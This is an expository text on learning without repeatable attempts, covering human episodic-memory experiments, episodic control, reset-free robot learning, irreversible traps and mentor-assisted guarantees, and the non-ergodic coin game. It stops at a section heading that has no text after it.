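A long project with people is harder still. A colleague who has read a badly worded proposal can't unread it, so a second attempt starts from a different state. Eight attempts at a three-month project would take two years if they ran one after another. Running them side by side would require eight teams, which would share some features but wouldn't be the same team. (A robot that breaks a glass has a similar problem.)

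Whether a task can be restarted doesn't depend on whether a program can check the result. DeepSeek's training system, for example, checks some tasks automatically by running code or comparing answers, and scores others with a trained reward model. GRPO can use either kind of reward. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | A program can check the result | Someone has to judge the result |
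|---|---|---|
| Easy to restart | A mathematics problem with a known answer | A short story |
| Hard to restart | A bid in a live auction | A year of managing a team |

A model can easily write eight versions of a short story, but it is hard to decide which is best. Better automatic checking would help with that. It would not help an agent bidding in a live auction, where the result is already clear but the agent can't go back and bid differently against the same people.

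Restarting can make checking easier. Lei and colleagues' STATE2STATE first explores a text environment at random and picks some of the observations it finds as targets. It then replays the actions that led to each target three times from the same start, and keeps the target only if it appears every time. The model practises reaching these targets and gets a reward of 1 when its observation matches, so no person has to write the tasks or the checks.

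This practice prepared models for ordinary training on tasks written by people. It raised the final success rate of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters from 86.1 to 92.0 percent in ALFWorld, and from 49.6 to 55.5 percent in ScienceWorld, a simulation of simple science experiments. The prepared models also had more training in total, so the same amount of ordinary training might have done just as well.

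After training, the agent usually gets one attempt at the user's task. Repetition during training helps only to the extent that the new task shares features with the practised ones, though a model may also solve problems quite unlike them. To learn from that single attempt, the agent would need to compare it with something other than the mean reward of a group of attempts. PPO's critic can provide that comparison, but only after learning from many other attempts at similar tasks.

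## Human memory: choosing from a few similar past episodes

People often get only one attempt too. Someone choosing a job or a flat can't try each option eight times from the same starting point, and usually hasn't faced that exact choice before.

Gershman and Daw (2017) addressed this problem in *Reinforcement Learning and Episodic Memory in Humans and Animals*. Psychologists had explained many human choices with running averages, which people seem to update after each reward much as Q-learning updates its table. But the experiments typically offered a few simple options, such as four slot machines, and repeated them many times. Outside the laboratory, situations have many features, some of them hidden, and the exact same situation may never occur twice. A person who kept a separate average for each situation would do as badly as the learner with the running clock.

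Gershman and Daw proposed that people and animals also use episodic memory, the memory of individual events, such as one dinner at one restaurant. They recall a few events that resemble the present one and judge an option by how those turned out. (The episodic bonuses used in NetHack have only the name in common with this.)

### Weighting past events by similarity

The proposal amounts to a weighted average. Suppose a person has taken action a in past states s₁, s₂ and so on, with returns R₁, R₂ and so on. If K(s, sᵢ) measures how similar the present state s is to a past one, the estimated value of the action is

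[ K(s, s₁) × R₁ + K(s, s₂) × R₂ + … ] / [ K(s, s₁) + K(s, s₂) + … ]

Someone wondering whether to try a new ramen shop might remember three meals at other places. The first has a similarity of 0.8 to the new shop and was worth 10, the second has a similarity of 0.3 and was worth 2, and the third has a similarity of 0.1 and was worth 0. The estimate for the new shop is the average of these values weighted by similarity, (8 + 0.6 + 0)/1.2, or about 7.2. Economists have a related model called case-based decision theory, which *Case based decision neuroscience* connects with research on the brain.

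If K is 1 for identical states and 0 for all others, the formula is the same as a lookup table and gives no estimate for the new shop. If K is the same for every past meal, the estimate is the plain average of 4, whatever the shop is like. The formula is useful only with a similarity measure between these extremes, and the estimate depends heavily on which measure is used.

The similarities above might reflect the kind of food. If the person compared prices and neighbourhoods instead, the similarities might be 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8, and the estimate would fall to about 1.3. The three memories don't show which comparison is better. To find out whether food or price predicts a good meal, the person needs other meals that share those properties. The estimate therefore still relies on a form of the repeatable-state assumption, because whatever made the earlier meals good or bad has to recur, even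 if the situation itself doesn't, and the similarity measure has to pick it out.

An estimate from a few memories is also noisy. Three memories weighted 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 give an estimate about as unreliable as a plain average of two returns. More memories would help, but close matches become rare as the number of relevant features grows. Suppose each feature varies evenly between 0 and 1, and a past event counts as similar only if every feature is within 0.1 of its present value. About one event in 25 qualifies when there are two features, and about one in ten million when there are ten.

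### One reward, two steps back

In the three-state corridor, the reward at the end had no effect on the middle state until the second pass. *One-shot learning and behavioral eligibility traces in sequential decision making* (Lehmann, Xu and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people also need a second pass.

Participants moved through a set of pictures by choosing one of two actions at each, until they found a picture that stood for a reward. On the first attempt, any three actions led to the reward, and the program treated the three that the participant chose as correct from then on. The next attempts began from new pictures but led back to ones the participants had already seen. When participants returned to the picture two steps before the reward, having seen it once and received one reward, they chose the correct action 85 percent of the time. A learner that passes value back one step at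 a time would still choose correctly 50 percent of the time.

Lehmann and colleagues tested whether people simply repeat what they did the last time they saw a picture. Ten other participants came back to the same picture before receiving any reward. They repeated their earlier action 56 percent of the time, which is not reliably different from chance. Versions with sounds or screen locations instead of pictures gave similar results to the main experiment.

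This fast learning doesn't require anyone to recall an event. Lehmann and colleagues explain it with eligibility traces, which are fading records of recent states and actions that let one reward update all of them at once. TD-Gammon's λ has the same effect. Participants also saw exactly the same picture again, so the experiment doesn't test what people do in a merely similar situation.

### Reminding people of a single choice

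Stronger evidence for episodic memory comes from experiments that remind people of one particular event. In *Reminders of past choices bias decisions for reward in humans* (2017), Bornstein, Khaw and colleagues had 21 people make 130 choices between two slot machines, each of which could win or lose them $5. The chance of winning on each machine drifted over time. Every choice also produced a "ticket" with a photograph of a different everyday object.

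Now and then, the researchers showed a photograph from an earlier choice, made 39 trials before on average, and asked whether the participant recognised it. If the old ticket had won, participants became more likely to pick the same machine on their next turn, and if it had lost, they became more likely to pick the other one. The effect was about as large as that of a reward received two or three trials ago. A running average can't explain this, because with a step size of 0.2 it gives a result from 39 updates ago about a six-thousandth of the weight of the latest one, and the photograph gave no new information about either machine.

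Bornstein and colleagues had strongly encouraged people to remember the tickets, which may have changed how they chose. But the researchers also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which 20 people chose among four slot machines without any tickets. They compared a running-average model with one in which people recall just one past result for each machine, usually a recent one. The one-result model fitted the choices of all 20 people better, and models with more recalled results fitted no better than that.

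When payoffs keep changing, people may lose little by relying on one past result instead of a much less noisy average, because old results are then a poor guide. Ramírez-Ruiz and Ebitz (2025), in *Noisy Memory Generates Value in Changing Environments*, simulated agents that remember rewards imperfectly. In several standard tasks, these agents did about as well as a simple agent with perfect memory, or better.

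One memory can also bring back others. Bornstein and Norman, in *Reinstated episodic context guides sampling-based decisions for reward*, found that a reminder makes people's choices depend on other decisions they made in the same context. *Developmental changes in memory structure and precision alter the use of retrieved episodes* reports a two-day version with 106 people aged 8 to 25. On the first day, they made 240 choices among three pirates on six islands, each shown with a picture of an object. On the second day, they chose among the same pirates and occasionally saw pictures from the day before.

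At every age, a picture made people more likely to choose the pirate they had chosen when they first saw it. Whether that choice had been rewarded made only a marginal difference, which means that much of the effect was a tendency to repeat an action. Older participants also tended to choose the pirate that had done best on the whole island, and across the full group this effect was about as strong as that of a reward three trials earlier. Yet participants correctly identified which island an object came from only 18 percent of the time, when guessing would give 17 percent.

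The rewards across an island predicted choices better than a separate average for each island did, which is evidence against the idea that people simply store such averages and the picture revives them. Pictures from early in a visit to an island also had a stronger effect, which a single stored average wouldn't explain.

### When people use averages and when they use episodes

Nicholas, Daw and colleagues (2022) put the two kinds of memory in competition in *Uncertainty alters the balance between incremental learning and episodic memory*. On each trial, 254 participants chose between cards from two coloured decks. One deck paid 63 cents on average and the other 37, but the decks swapped every 10 trials on average in one condition and every 20 in the other. Each card also showed an object. If a participant chose the card, its object could come back once, 9 to 30 trials later, with the same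 value.

Sometimes the two sources conflicted, as when an object that had paid well turned up on a card from the deck that was currently worse. In these cases, people relied somewhat more on the object when the decks swapped often and just after a swap, when a running average is least reliable. Choices that followed the object's value took longer, as expected if recalling an event takes longer than consulting a stored average. The overall result was the same in a second group of 223 people.

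This division of labour is sensible because averaging requires many results from a source that stays the same, whereas using a single memory requires only one good match. But participants in the task knew that a returning object would have its old value. In ordinary life, people have to judge whether a match is good enough.

In *One-shot reinforcement learning decisions engage the hippocampus*, Iyer, Gerraty and colleagues (2025) scanned the brains of 31 people during a similar task. The hippocampus, a region important for episodic memory, was more active when a choice fitted the remembered value of an object. In the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, activity during a choice was more similar to activity when the person first received that object's reward than to activity at other moments with an equal reward. This suggests that people were recalling the particular event as well as its value.

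Hippocampal activity also rose with the learned value of the chosen deck, which the researchers hadn't expected. The brain apparently doesn't store episodes and averages in separate places. The review *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus* describes experiments on mice that support this. Switching off one pathway inside the hippocampus impaired learning from a single experience but left gradual learning intact, while switching off a different part of the hippocampus slowed gradual learning from recent rewards.

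The hippocampus may help people learn the average reward of each option by keeping similar options distinct in memory. Van Geen, Lempert and colleagues (2025), in *The precision of hippocampal representations predicts incremental value-learning across the adult lifespan*, had 251 adults learn the values of four similar-looking houses by trial and error. If someone mixes up two of the houses, their average for each will include rewards from the other, which is another case of aliasing.

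Running averages may be too simple to explain human choices even in the repetitive tasks they were meant for. In *Hybrid neural-cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) replaced parts of the usual models with neural networks and fitted the resulting models to a large set of human choices. They conclude that a successful model needs flexible memory variables that hold a rich record of the past. This leaves open whether the record consists of separate episodes.

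### Deciding later which features matter

A checkers program with weighted features has to select which features to track while it is learning, but a person who remembers whole events can decide afterwards which features matter. Nicholas and Mattar tested whether people do this in *Episodic memory facilitates flexible decision making via access to detailed events* (2025).

In each round, participants saw six coloured items, each with a reward. After a 90-second distraction, they received offers such as "red" or "animal", which were worth the total reward of all the items that matched. Suppose a red dog was worth 3, a red chair −5 and a blue dog 6. "Red" is worth −2 and "animal" 9, so a person should refuse the first offer and accept the second. The red dog counts towards both offers, so a single similarity measure fixed in advance wouldn't work.

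Participants made the right choice a little over 60 percent of the time. They took longer in rounds where they could later recall more items, and the rewards they remembered predicted their choices slightly better than the true rewards did. Both findings suggest that they were adding up individual memories when the offer came. In later experiments, the researchers sometimes announced beforehand which feature would matter, so that people could keep a running total for it. Without the announcement, people relied on individual memories. The preprint covers four experiments with 472 people, and a later version covers five with 535.

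Eye movements show the process more directly. In *Flexible decisions arise from resource-rational memory sampling*, Nicholas, Chen and Mattar (2026) had people make decisions while facing a blank screen. The participants looked towards the places where they had earlier seen the relevant items, and where they looked influenced what they chose.

### Programs that look up past episodes

In 2016, Blundell and colleagues built a program along these lines called model-free episodic control. At the end of each attempt, it records the return that followed each action in each state, replacing an earlier record only if the new return is higher. In a familiar state, the program takes the action with the highest recorded return. In a new state, it estimates each action's value by averaging the returns recorded for that action in the most similar stored states.

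Zeng, Diekmann and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling the function of episodic memory in spatial learning*, compared episodic control with two versions of DQN in simulated mazes. One version stored its experiences and trained on them repeatedly, while the other used each experience once. All three methods received only camera images of the maze. Episodic control compressed each image from 21,168 numbers to 256, roughly preserving the distances between images, and averaged over the five nearest images. It generally learned fastest, because one successful trip was enough to record a route. The advantage mattered only when the maze was complicated and the number of attempts was small.

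The version of DQN that reused its experiences could end up with better routes than episodic control. According to *Why might animals remember?*, episodic control tends to explore less and get stuck with a good but suboptimal solution. It repeats the best route it has recorded, so it has little chance to find a better one.

Keeping only the highest return causes a different problem when results are random. Suppose one action always returns 5, while another returns 10 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. Once the second action has returned 10, its entry stays at 10, so the program keeps choosing it even though its average return is only 1. The rule suits environments without randomness, such as the original Atari setup.

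Neural episodic control, which Pritzel and colleagues introduced in 2017, averages the stored values of similar states, giving closer states more weight. It also learns how to measure similarity, by training a neural network so that these averages predict returns better. The method can use a new result almost at once, but the network needs a lot of experience before its distances are very useful. *Semiparametric Reinforcement Learning* describes relying on stored episodes as an advantage early in learning and a disadvantage in the long run, and combines them with an ordinary DQN to get around this.

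Yalnizyan-Carson and Richards (2022), in *Forgetting Enhances Episodic Control With Structured Memories*, show how much the similarity measure matters. Their agent searched for a reward in mazes on a 20-by-20 grid and always followed the nearest stored memory. In some runs, the code for each square was unrelated to its position, so if the agent had forgotten a square, the "nearest" memory could come from anywhere in the maze. In other runs, neighbouring squares had similar codes, so the agent could use a memory from a nearby square, where the best direction was probably the same. With these codes, it could forget a large share of its older memories without doing worse, and some forgetting helped a little by removing outdated information.

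Closeness can still mislead if it is measured in a straight line, as in one of the researchers' codes, because two squares on either side of a wall count as neighbours even if the walk between them is long. Another code was based on which squares an agent wandering at random would soon reach, so it took account of walls. But the researchers calculated it from a complete map of the maze, which an agent in a new place wouldn't have.

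Language-model agents can look up past episodes as text. A program saves a record of each run, finds the records most similar to the new task, and adds them to the model's prompt. A single run can then influence the next one without further training. The model can also read the old record and judge whether it applies, which a fixed formula can't do.

But a search for similar wording can return the wrong case. Two reports of a failing software test may look almost the same even though one test was out of date and the other had found a real error. An agent that follows the record of the first case may delete a test it should have kept. It can avoid this only if the record includes the reason deleting the first test was right, and the person who wrote the record may have left that out, not knowing it would matter.

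## Robots and irreversible actions: learning without a reset

When a robot pushes a cup out of reach, a person has to put it back before the robot can try again, and training may take thousands of attempts or more. A software agent that deletes the wrong test can usually restore it from a saved copy.

Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot learning to close a door. Once the door is closed, the robot can't practise again until it is open. Either a person opens it after every attempt, or the robot has to learn to open it too.

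Their formalism keeps the usual MDP but draws a starting state only once. After that, each attempt begins wherever the last one ended. To allow for occasional help, they let a person reset the environment with a small probability ε at each step, so the probabilities of the next state are

(1 − ε) × [ the environment's usual probabilities ] + ε × [ the starting-state probabilities ]

The average time between resets is then 1/ε steps. Ordinary training has a reset every 100 to 1,000 steps, which is a few seconds to a few minutes of operation. Sharma and colleagues think a person could reasonably intervene every few hours or days, or about once every 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps.

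A learner that trains without resets can be scored by testing its final policy from the usual starting states or by averaging its reward over its whole life. The two scores can differ sharply. In a simulated version of the door-closing task, an ordinary algorithm earned about as much reward per step over its life as one that also practised opening the door (0.37 against 0.33). But in the final test, the ordinary algorithm never closed the door, while the other always did. An agent that leaves the door shut keeps collecting the reward for a closed door but gets no more practice at closing it.

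### A second policy that undoes the first

Sharma and colleagues first reduced the resets given to a standard algorithm from one every 1,000 steps to one every 200,000. A simulated cheetah learned much less well, even though it only had to run across an endless plain and had nothing to undo. They attribute this to bootstrapping. Without resets, they argue, the chain of estimates that depend on one another grows so long that learning becomes unstable. When they cut the chain every 1,000 steps, by treating that step as if nothing followed it, the cheetah learned well again. The same change didn't fix the problem for a simulated fish that had to swim to a target, because the fish also has to leave the target before it can practise reaching it.

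The usual remedy is to train two policies and alternate between them. A forward policy gets rewards for doing the task, and a backward policy gets rewards for returning to a state from which the task can start. Sharma and colleagues compared this method with others on EARL, a set of simulated robot tasks, with a reset only every 100,000 to 400,000 steps. The table gives the final scores on three of the six tasks, where 1 is the maximum. The VaPRL method chooses which starting states to practise from.

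| Method | Move a mug | Close a door | Insert a peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary algorithm, rare resets | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Forward and backward policies, rare resets | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| VaPRL, rare resets | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| Ordinary algorithm, frequent resets | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On the peg task, the peg got stuck around the box it was meant to go into, and the robot rarely returned to a useful starting position. Frequent resets prevent this by keeping the learner near the start and the goal.

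Frequent resets also mean that a robot practises from fewer positions. When Sharma and colleagues tested the mug policies from positions all over the table, the policy trained with frequent resets lost 37 percent of its performance. The forward policy trained with a backward one lost 14 percent, and VaPRL lost 2 percent. Those two had practised from many more positions, much as an agent with an unlimited supply of game levels does.

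### Robots that start with some skill

Newer robots often begin with a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. The network has already learned from many human demonstrations, so it might cope better without resets. In *CRONOS*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this with two such models on 16 simulated tasks, such as putting an object on a plate. They trained the models further with reinforcement learning and varied how often the scene was reset. The table gives the success rates after this training.

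| Scene reset | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA |
|---|---|---|
| After every task | 65% | 65% |
| After every 4 tasks | 37% | 25% |
| After every 32 tasks | 0% | 2% |

The arm's starting position caused part of the trouble. Most demonstrations had begun with the arm in one fixed pose, but without resets, each task began with the arm wherever the last one had left it. Moving the arm back automatically before each task raised SpatialVLA's success rate by 25 points when resets came every 4 tasks and by 10 points when they came every 32.

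The objects were harder to deal with. They drifted apart as the robot worked until some were out of reach, and then every attempt failed and gave the robot nothing to learn from. Wu and colleagues tried training the robot to move objects back to usable places, but this did no better than the occasional resets alone. They point out that moving objects back is as hard to learn as the tasks themselves, and the robot can still knock something off the table while learning it.

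A simple script worked much better. Before each task, it checked whether any object had fallen or was out of reach, and reset the scene if so. This raised SpatialVLA's success rate from 14 to 64 percent. The script also outperformed the other methods when each was allowed the same 1,000 resets, so its advantage came largely from resetting at the right moments. With a real robot, a camera would have to recognise these scenes and a person would have to fix them.

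In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) measured how often such practice failed on a real arm and how much time the failures took. One policy moved a cube from a marked area into a tray, a second moved it back, and the system called a person when the cube was in neither place. An early version of the first policy worked when tested alone but failed all five times in this loop, again because the arm no longer started from its usual pose. With that corrected, the simplest schedule succeeded on 79 percent of attempts and spent 27 percent of its running time on failures. The policies did not learn during these sessions, so the experiment does not show whether practice would improve them.

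Telrandhe and Sharma also describe an earlier project that kept a robot hand practising for over 60 hours without a human reset, by choosing tasks so that each left things ready for another. More recent systems use language models for some of this planning. In *ENPIRE* (2026), coding agents write the reset routines, including one that finds a graphics card in its slot, pulls it out and places it ready for the next attempt. In *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026), vision-language models run the whole practice loop. All of these systems still need a state that the robot, or someone nearby, can restore.

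### Calling for help only when stuck

A robot that sometimes needs human help should be able to detect when it needs it. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) train a classifier to recognise states from which a robot can't return. A person provides the labels, but the method needs few of them. Once an object is out of reach, it stays there until someone helps, so a recording of the robot's run has a single point where the states change from recoverable to unrecoverable. The person can find that point by checking the middle of the recording, then the middle of the half that contains the change, and so on, which takes about 14 checks for a run of 10,000 steps.

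The learner then treats any unrecoverable state as worse than every recoverable one, and requests a reset when the classifier indicates that it is stuck. On simulated object-moving tasks, it needed about 100 interventions in 3 million steps, up to 15 times fewer than earlier methods. It still has to enter some unrecoverable states first, because it doesn't know in advance which states are unrecoverable.

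Nguyen and Cheng (2023), in *Provable Reset-free Reinforcement Learning by No-Regret Reduction*, gave the first algorithm of this kind with a proof. They turn the problem into a game between two players. One adjusts the policy to earn reward while avoiding a penalty for resets, and the other adjusts the penalty. If both players learn well, the agent's regret and its number of resets both grow more slowly than the number of episodes. For problems whose rewards and transition probabilities depend linearly on d known features, with K episodes of H steps each, both quantities grow no faster than

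√(d³ × H⁴ × K)

apart from constants and logarithms. Since there is at most one reset per episode, the bound on resets is informative only when K exceeds d³ × H⁴. With 10 features and 50 steps, that is about 6 billion episodes. The result establishes that such learning is possible, and doesn't tell an engineer how many resets to expect.

The proof also assumes that, from every state in which an episode begins, some policy avoids a reset. Nguyen and Cheng explain why assuming this only for the first episode isn't enough. Suppose a wrong first action forces a reset, and the person can only put the agent back in a state where every action forces another reset. An agent that doesn't know which action to avoid may take it and will then need a reset in every later episode.

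### Heaven or Hell

Marcus Hutter's "HeavenHell" example, described in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, is simpler still and involves no person. It has two possible environments. In the first, action A leads to heaven, where the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step whatever it does, and action B leads to hell, where it always receives 0. In the second, the two actions are swapped. The agent cannot tell which environment it is in before its first action.

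No learner can do well in both environments. Let p be the probability that the learner takes action A first. It has no evidence yet, so p is the same in both. The best policy in either one collects m units of reward over m steps. In the first environment, the learner goes to hell with probability 1 − p and loses all m units, so its expected regret is (1 − p) × m. In the second, it goes to hell with probability p, so its expected regret is p × m. These two regrets add up to m, so the larger is at least m/2. Tossing a fair coin gives an expected regret of m/2 in both environments, and any other rule does worse in one of them.

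The learner knows which environment it is in after the first reward, but it can no longer use that knowledge. If it could choose again at every step, as with two slot machines, it would switch after a single 0 and lose at most 1 unit of reward, however long the run.

Caution doesn't help either. Suppose a third action, waiting, gives a reward of 0.5 and lets the agent choose again. An agent that waits forever has a regret of m/2 in both environments. An agent that stops waiting at any point then gets 1 per step in one environment and 0 in the other, which also averages 0.5. The average regret over the two environments is therefore m/2 for every strategy.

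Kosoy (2019) points out in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that algorithms that keep exploring at random, as Q-learning usually does, eventually enter every trap they encounter.

### Four ways to restore a guarantee

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) surveys the assumptions theorists use to get around the problem of irreversible errors. The most common is that the agent can recover from any error, as in a communicating environment. Leike uses a weaker version, which compares an agent that follows the worst possible policy before switching to the best one with an agent that follows the best policy all along. The gap between their prospects at the time of the switch must shrink toward zero as the switch comes later. Under this assumption, and with suitable discounting, a learner whose policy approaches the best one has a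 regret per step that goes to zero. The assumption is false wherever a mistake does permanent harm. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which can't make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards.

Some theorists get a similar effect by changing how they score the agent. They compare it with the best policy from whatever state it has reached, so past mistakes don't count against it. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* defends this as fairer, since the agent in Heaven or Hell had too little information to choose correctly and made only one wrong decision. This is a reasonable way to judge the agent's reasoning. But Plaut and colleagues object that it counts an agent in hell as a success, because all the agent's remaining actions are equally good, so the score doesn't help anyone decide whether to let the agent drive.

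A second assumption is that someone will reset the environment. This takes labour, and it doesn't help where a reset is impossible. Kosoy adds that guarantees for episodic learning allow many fatal mistakes during training. Engineers can accept such mistakes in a simulator, but a simulator may leave out the detail that makes an action fatal in surgery or on a spacecraft.

The third is that the agent starts with enough information to avoid the traps. In some work this is an exact specification of the unsafe actions, and in other work it is a policy known to be safe. Someone must have that information and be able to write it down. Finally, the agent may be able to ask a mentor, which takes the mentor's time and works only as well as the mentor's judgement.

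### An advisor who avoids traps

In Kosoy's version of the fourth approach, the agent can take an action itself or delegate the choice to an advisor. The advisor's action affects the environment in the usual way, and the agent sees what the advisor did and what happened.

Kosoy assumes that the advisor never takes an action that lowers the best long-run reward still available, so it never enters a trap. Kosoy also assumes that, in every state, the advisor has at least some fixed minimum chance of taking an action that is optimal in the long run. A mediocre advisor can meet both conditions. For example, if there are ten slot machines and no traps, an advisor that picks machines at random meets them. An agent that always delegated to this advisor would never improve, so it has to learn to act for itself.

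The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, one of which is true. Each describes how the environment works and how the advisor behaves in it. At regular intervals, the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action can't lead into a trap, and the agent takes it. Otherwise, it delegates to the advisor. It updates the probabilities after every step and drops hypotheses that become too unlikely.

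In Heaven or Hell, the agent needs to delegate only once. The advisor never takes action B under one hypothesis and never takes action A under the other, so neither action passes the check. The agent therefore delegates, and the advisor takes it to heaven.

Kosoy proves a bound on total regret that grows as the horizon to the power 3/4, and a bound on the number of delegations that grows as the horizon to the power 1/4. The horizon is 1/(1 − γ) for a discount factor γ. If it becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on delegations grows only tenfold and the bound on regret per step falls to a tenth. As the horizon grows, the agent can therefore approach the best possible performance, even with a mediocre advisor, while asking for help less and less often.

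The proof needs finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses, and the regret bound grows faster than the number of hypotheses. Describing a real environment could easily take more hypotheses than any computer could list. The designer also has to set the algorithm's parameters in advance for a particular horizon.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar states

With a finite number of states, an agent can in principle ask a mentor about each one once. Plaut and colleagues wanted a guarantee for infinitely many states, since an agent in the real world probably never sees exactly the same state twice. Their agent starts with no knowledge of the environment and never observes a reward. It learns only by asking the mentor, who shows what they would do in the current state.

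To use one answer in another state, the agent needs a notion of similarity. Plaut and colleagues describe each state by n numbers, so that any two states are some distance apart. They then assume what they call local generalisation. If the agent copies what the mentor would do in state s′ while it is really in state s, the probabilities of the next state differ from those under the mentor's own choice in s by at most

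L × (distance between s and s′)

where L is a constant. A doctor who knows how to treat a 3 mm spot on an X-ray can probably treat a 3.1 mm spot the same way. If the risk jumps at exactly 3 mm, size alone is a bad description, and a better one would put the two spots far apart.

The algorithm learns to predict the mentor's choices, partly by querying the mentor at random times. In each state, it predicts the mentor's action, then finds the nearest earlier state where it queried because the situation was unfamiliar and the mentor chose that same action. The agent takes the action if that earlier state is close enough and otherwise queries the mentor. In Heaven or Hell, it has no earlier answers at the first step, so it queries the mentor and copies the mentor's action.

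A rough calculation with n = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms, shows why this works. Suppose the agent acts for T = 100 million steps. The algorithm asks roughly a million random questions (T^(3/4)), which is enough to keep the number of wrong predictions to about 100. It counts a state as familiar if it lies within 0.0001 (1/√T) of an earlier one, so a wrong prediction in a familiar state adds at most about 0.0001 to the chance of a disastrous change of state. Together, the 100 wrong predictions add about 0.01. A disaster could wipe out the reward from all 100 million steps, so the expected regret is about a million, or 1 percent of the maximum.

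The proof controls the total chance of disaster over the whole run, because even a tiny chance per step would add up. For n dimensions, both the regret and the number of questions grow roughly as

T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2)

The regret per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help both go to zero as T grows, but very slowly when a state takes many numbers to describe. As with human memory, close matches become rare as the number of dimensions grows. With n = 10, and again leaving out constants, the bound allows the agent to ask on about half of the first million steps. For the allowed share to fall to 1 percent, T must be about 10⁴⁴.

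The mentor's policy must also belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Two kinds of class are covered, and for the broader one, the next state can't be too predictable. The agent must also measure distances between states perfectly, which Plaut and colleagues compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. Nobody has built such a detector, and they say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

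The two guarantees also differ. Kosoy's agent can outperform its advisor, but the advisor must never enter a trap. Plaut and colleagues allow any mentor and measure regret against that mentor's performance, so an agent that follows its mentor into a trap still meets the guarantee.

### Whether a good prior is enough

One could object that sensible agents don't face Heaven or Hell. People avoid cliffs without having fallen off one because they already believe falling is dangerous. In Bayesian terms, they have a good prior, meaning the probabilities they assign before any experience of their own are roughly right.

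The proof is compatible with this. If an agent's prior gives the first environment a 99 percent probability, it takes action A and expects to lose only 1 percent of the available reward, but it still loses everything if it is in the second environment. Acting on an accurate prior improves the agent's average reward across the two environments, while the proof concerns its reward in the worse one.

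*Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* proves that if some policy approaches the best possible average reward in every environment of a class, then so does a Bayesian agent that gives each of those environments nonzero probability. The theorem applies to ergodic MDPs, but not to the two environments of Heaven or Hell, because no policy succeeds in both.

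An agent can't count on experience to correct a bad prior about traps. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove this for AIXI, an idealised Bayesian agent that considers every computable environment. They construct a "dogmatic prior", under which the agent believes that departing from an arbitrarily chosen policy probably leads to hell.

Suppose the policy is to stay in one room. The agent believes that leaving will either bring a reward of 0 forever or lead to a normal world, and it considers the first ten times as likely. If values run from 0 to 1, leaving has an expected value of at most 1/11, or about 0.09, even if the normal world has a value of 1. The agent therefore stays as long as it expects more than that from the room. Both hypotheses make the same predictions about life in the room, so the odds remain ten to one however long the agent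 stays there.

Leike and Hutter note that extra exploration can alleviate the problem. But an agent can't tell from inside the room whether it is right to believe that leaving leads to hell. If it is right, exploring to test the belief will send it there.

Even if the objection holds, an agent has to learn that an action is fatal in some way other than trying it. People know about cliffs partly because others have fallen, and because cliffs are much alike. Kosoy accepts that avoiding traps requires prior knowledge, and argues that for any task people can do, somebody already has that knowledge. Getting it into the algorithm is difficult because much of it is intuitive and hard to state formally. One way to pass it on is to have the agent ask an advisor.

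An agent might also learn from harm that it survives. Plaut and colleagues mention someone who becomes more careful with food after surviving serious food poisoning. Their model doesn't cover this kind of learning, and they leave it to future work. It would require survivable cases to share features with fatal ones, so that the agent could recognise the fatal ones in advance.

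## A repeated gamble: the average over many runs and the fate of one

A trap harms an agent in one step, but an agent can also ruin itself slowly by accepting the same favourable-looking bet every round. This can happen because most reinforcement learning algorithms maximise the expected return, which is an average over many separate runs, while a single agent goes through only one of them.

*Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a coin game devised by Ole Peters of the London Mathematical Laboratory. A player starts with 100 and stakes everything on each toss of a fair coin. Heads raises the player's wealth by 50 percent and tails cuts it by 40 percent. Expected wealth grows by 5 percent a round, so after 100 rounds it is 100 × 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 13,150.

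The typical player gets 50 heads and 50 tails. One head and one tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, whichever comes first, so this player ends with 100 × 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5, which is also the median. After two rounds, the four equally likely results are 225, 90, 90 and 36, which average 110.25 although three of them are below 100. After 100 rounds, about 14 percent of players are ahead. More than half of the expected amount comes from runs with at least 71 heads, which happen about once in 60,000 runs.

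The expected amount would matter to an individual if the players shared their winnings. Suppose each player tosses a separate coin, and after every round they pool their money and divide it equally. In the long run, two players lose about 0.2 percent a round, three gain about 1.6 percent, and a very large group gains nearly 5 percent. Peters and Adamou (2018), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, accept an expected value as a guide if there is a real pool like this, or if the quantity is ergodic, so that one long run has the same average as many separate runs. A lone player in the coin game has no such pool, and the amount they hold is not ergodic.

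### The stake that grows fastest

Now let the player stake only a fraction f of their wealth each round. Heads then multiplies wealth by 1 + 0.5f and tails by 1 − 0.4f. Over a long run the two come up about equally often, and each pair multiplies wealth by

(1 + 0.5f) × (1 − 0.4f) = 1 + 0.1f − 0.2f²

The slope of this expression is 0.1 − 0.4f, which is zero when f is 0.25. A player who always stakes a quarter of their wealth multiplies it by 1.0125 for each pair, which is growth of about 0.6 percent a round. Gamblers know this rule as the Kelly criterion. With a stake of one half, each pair multiplies wealth by exactly 1, and with any larger stake it shrinks in the long run.

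The expected amount grows by 5 percent of the stake each round, so a player who maximises the expected amount stakes everything, however many rounds remain.

### What PPO learned from the game

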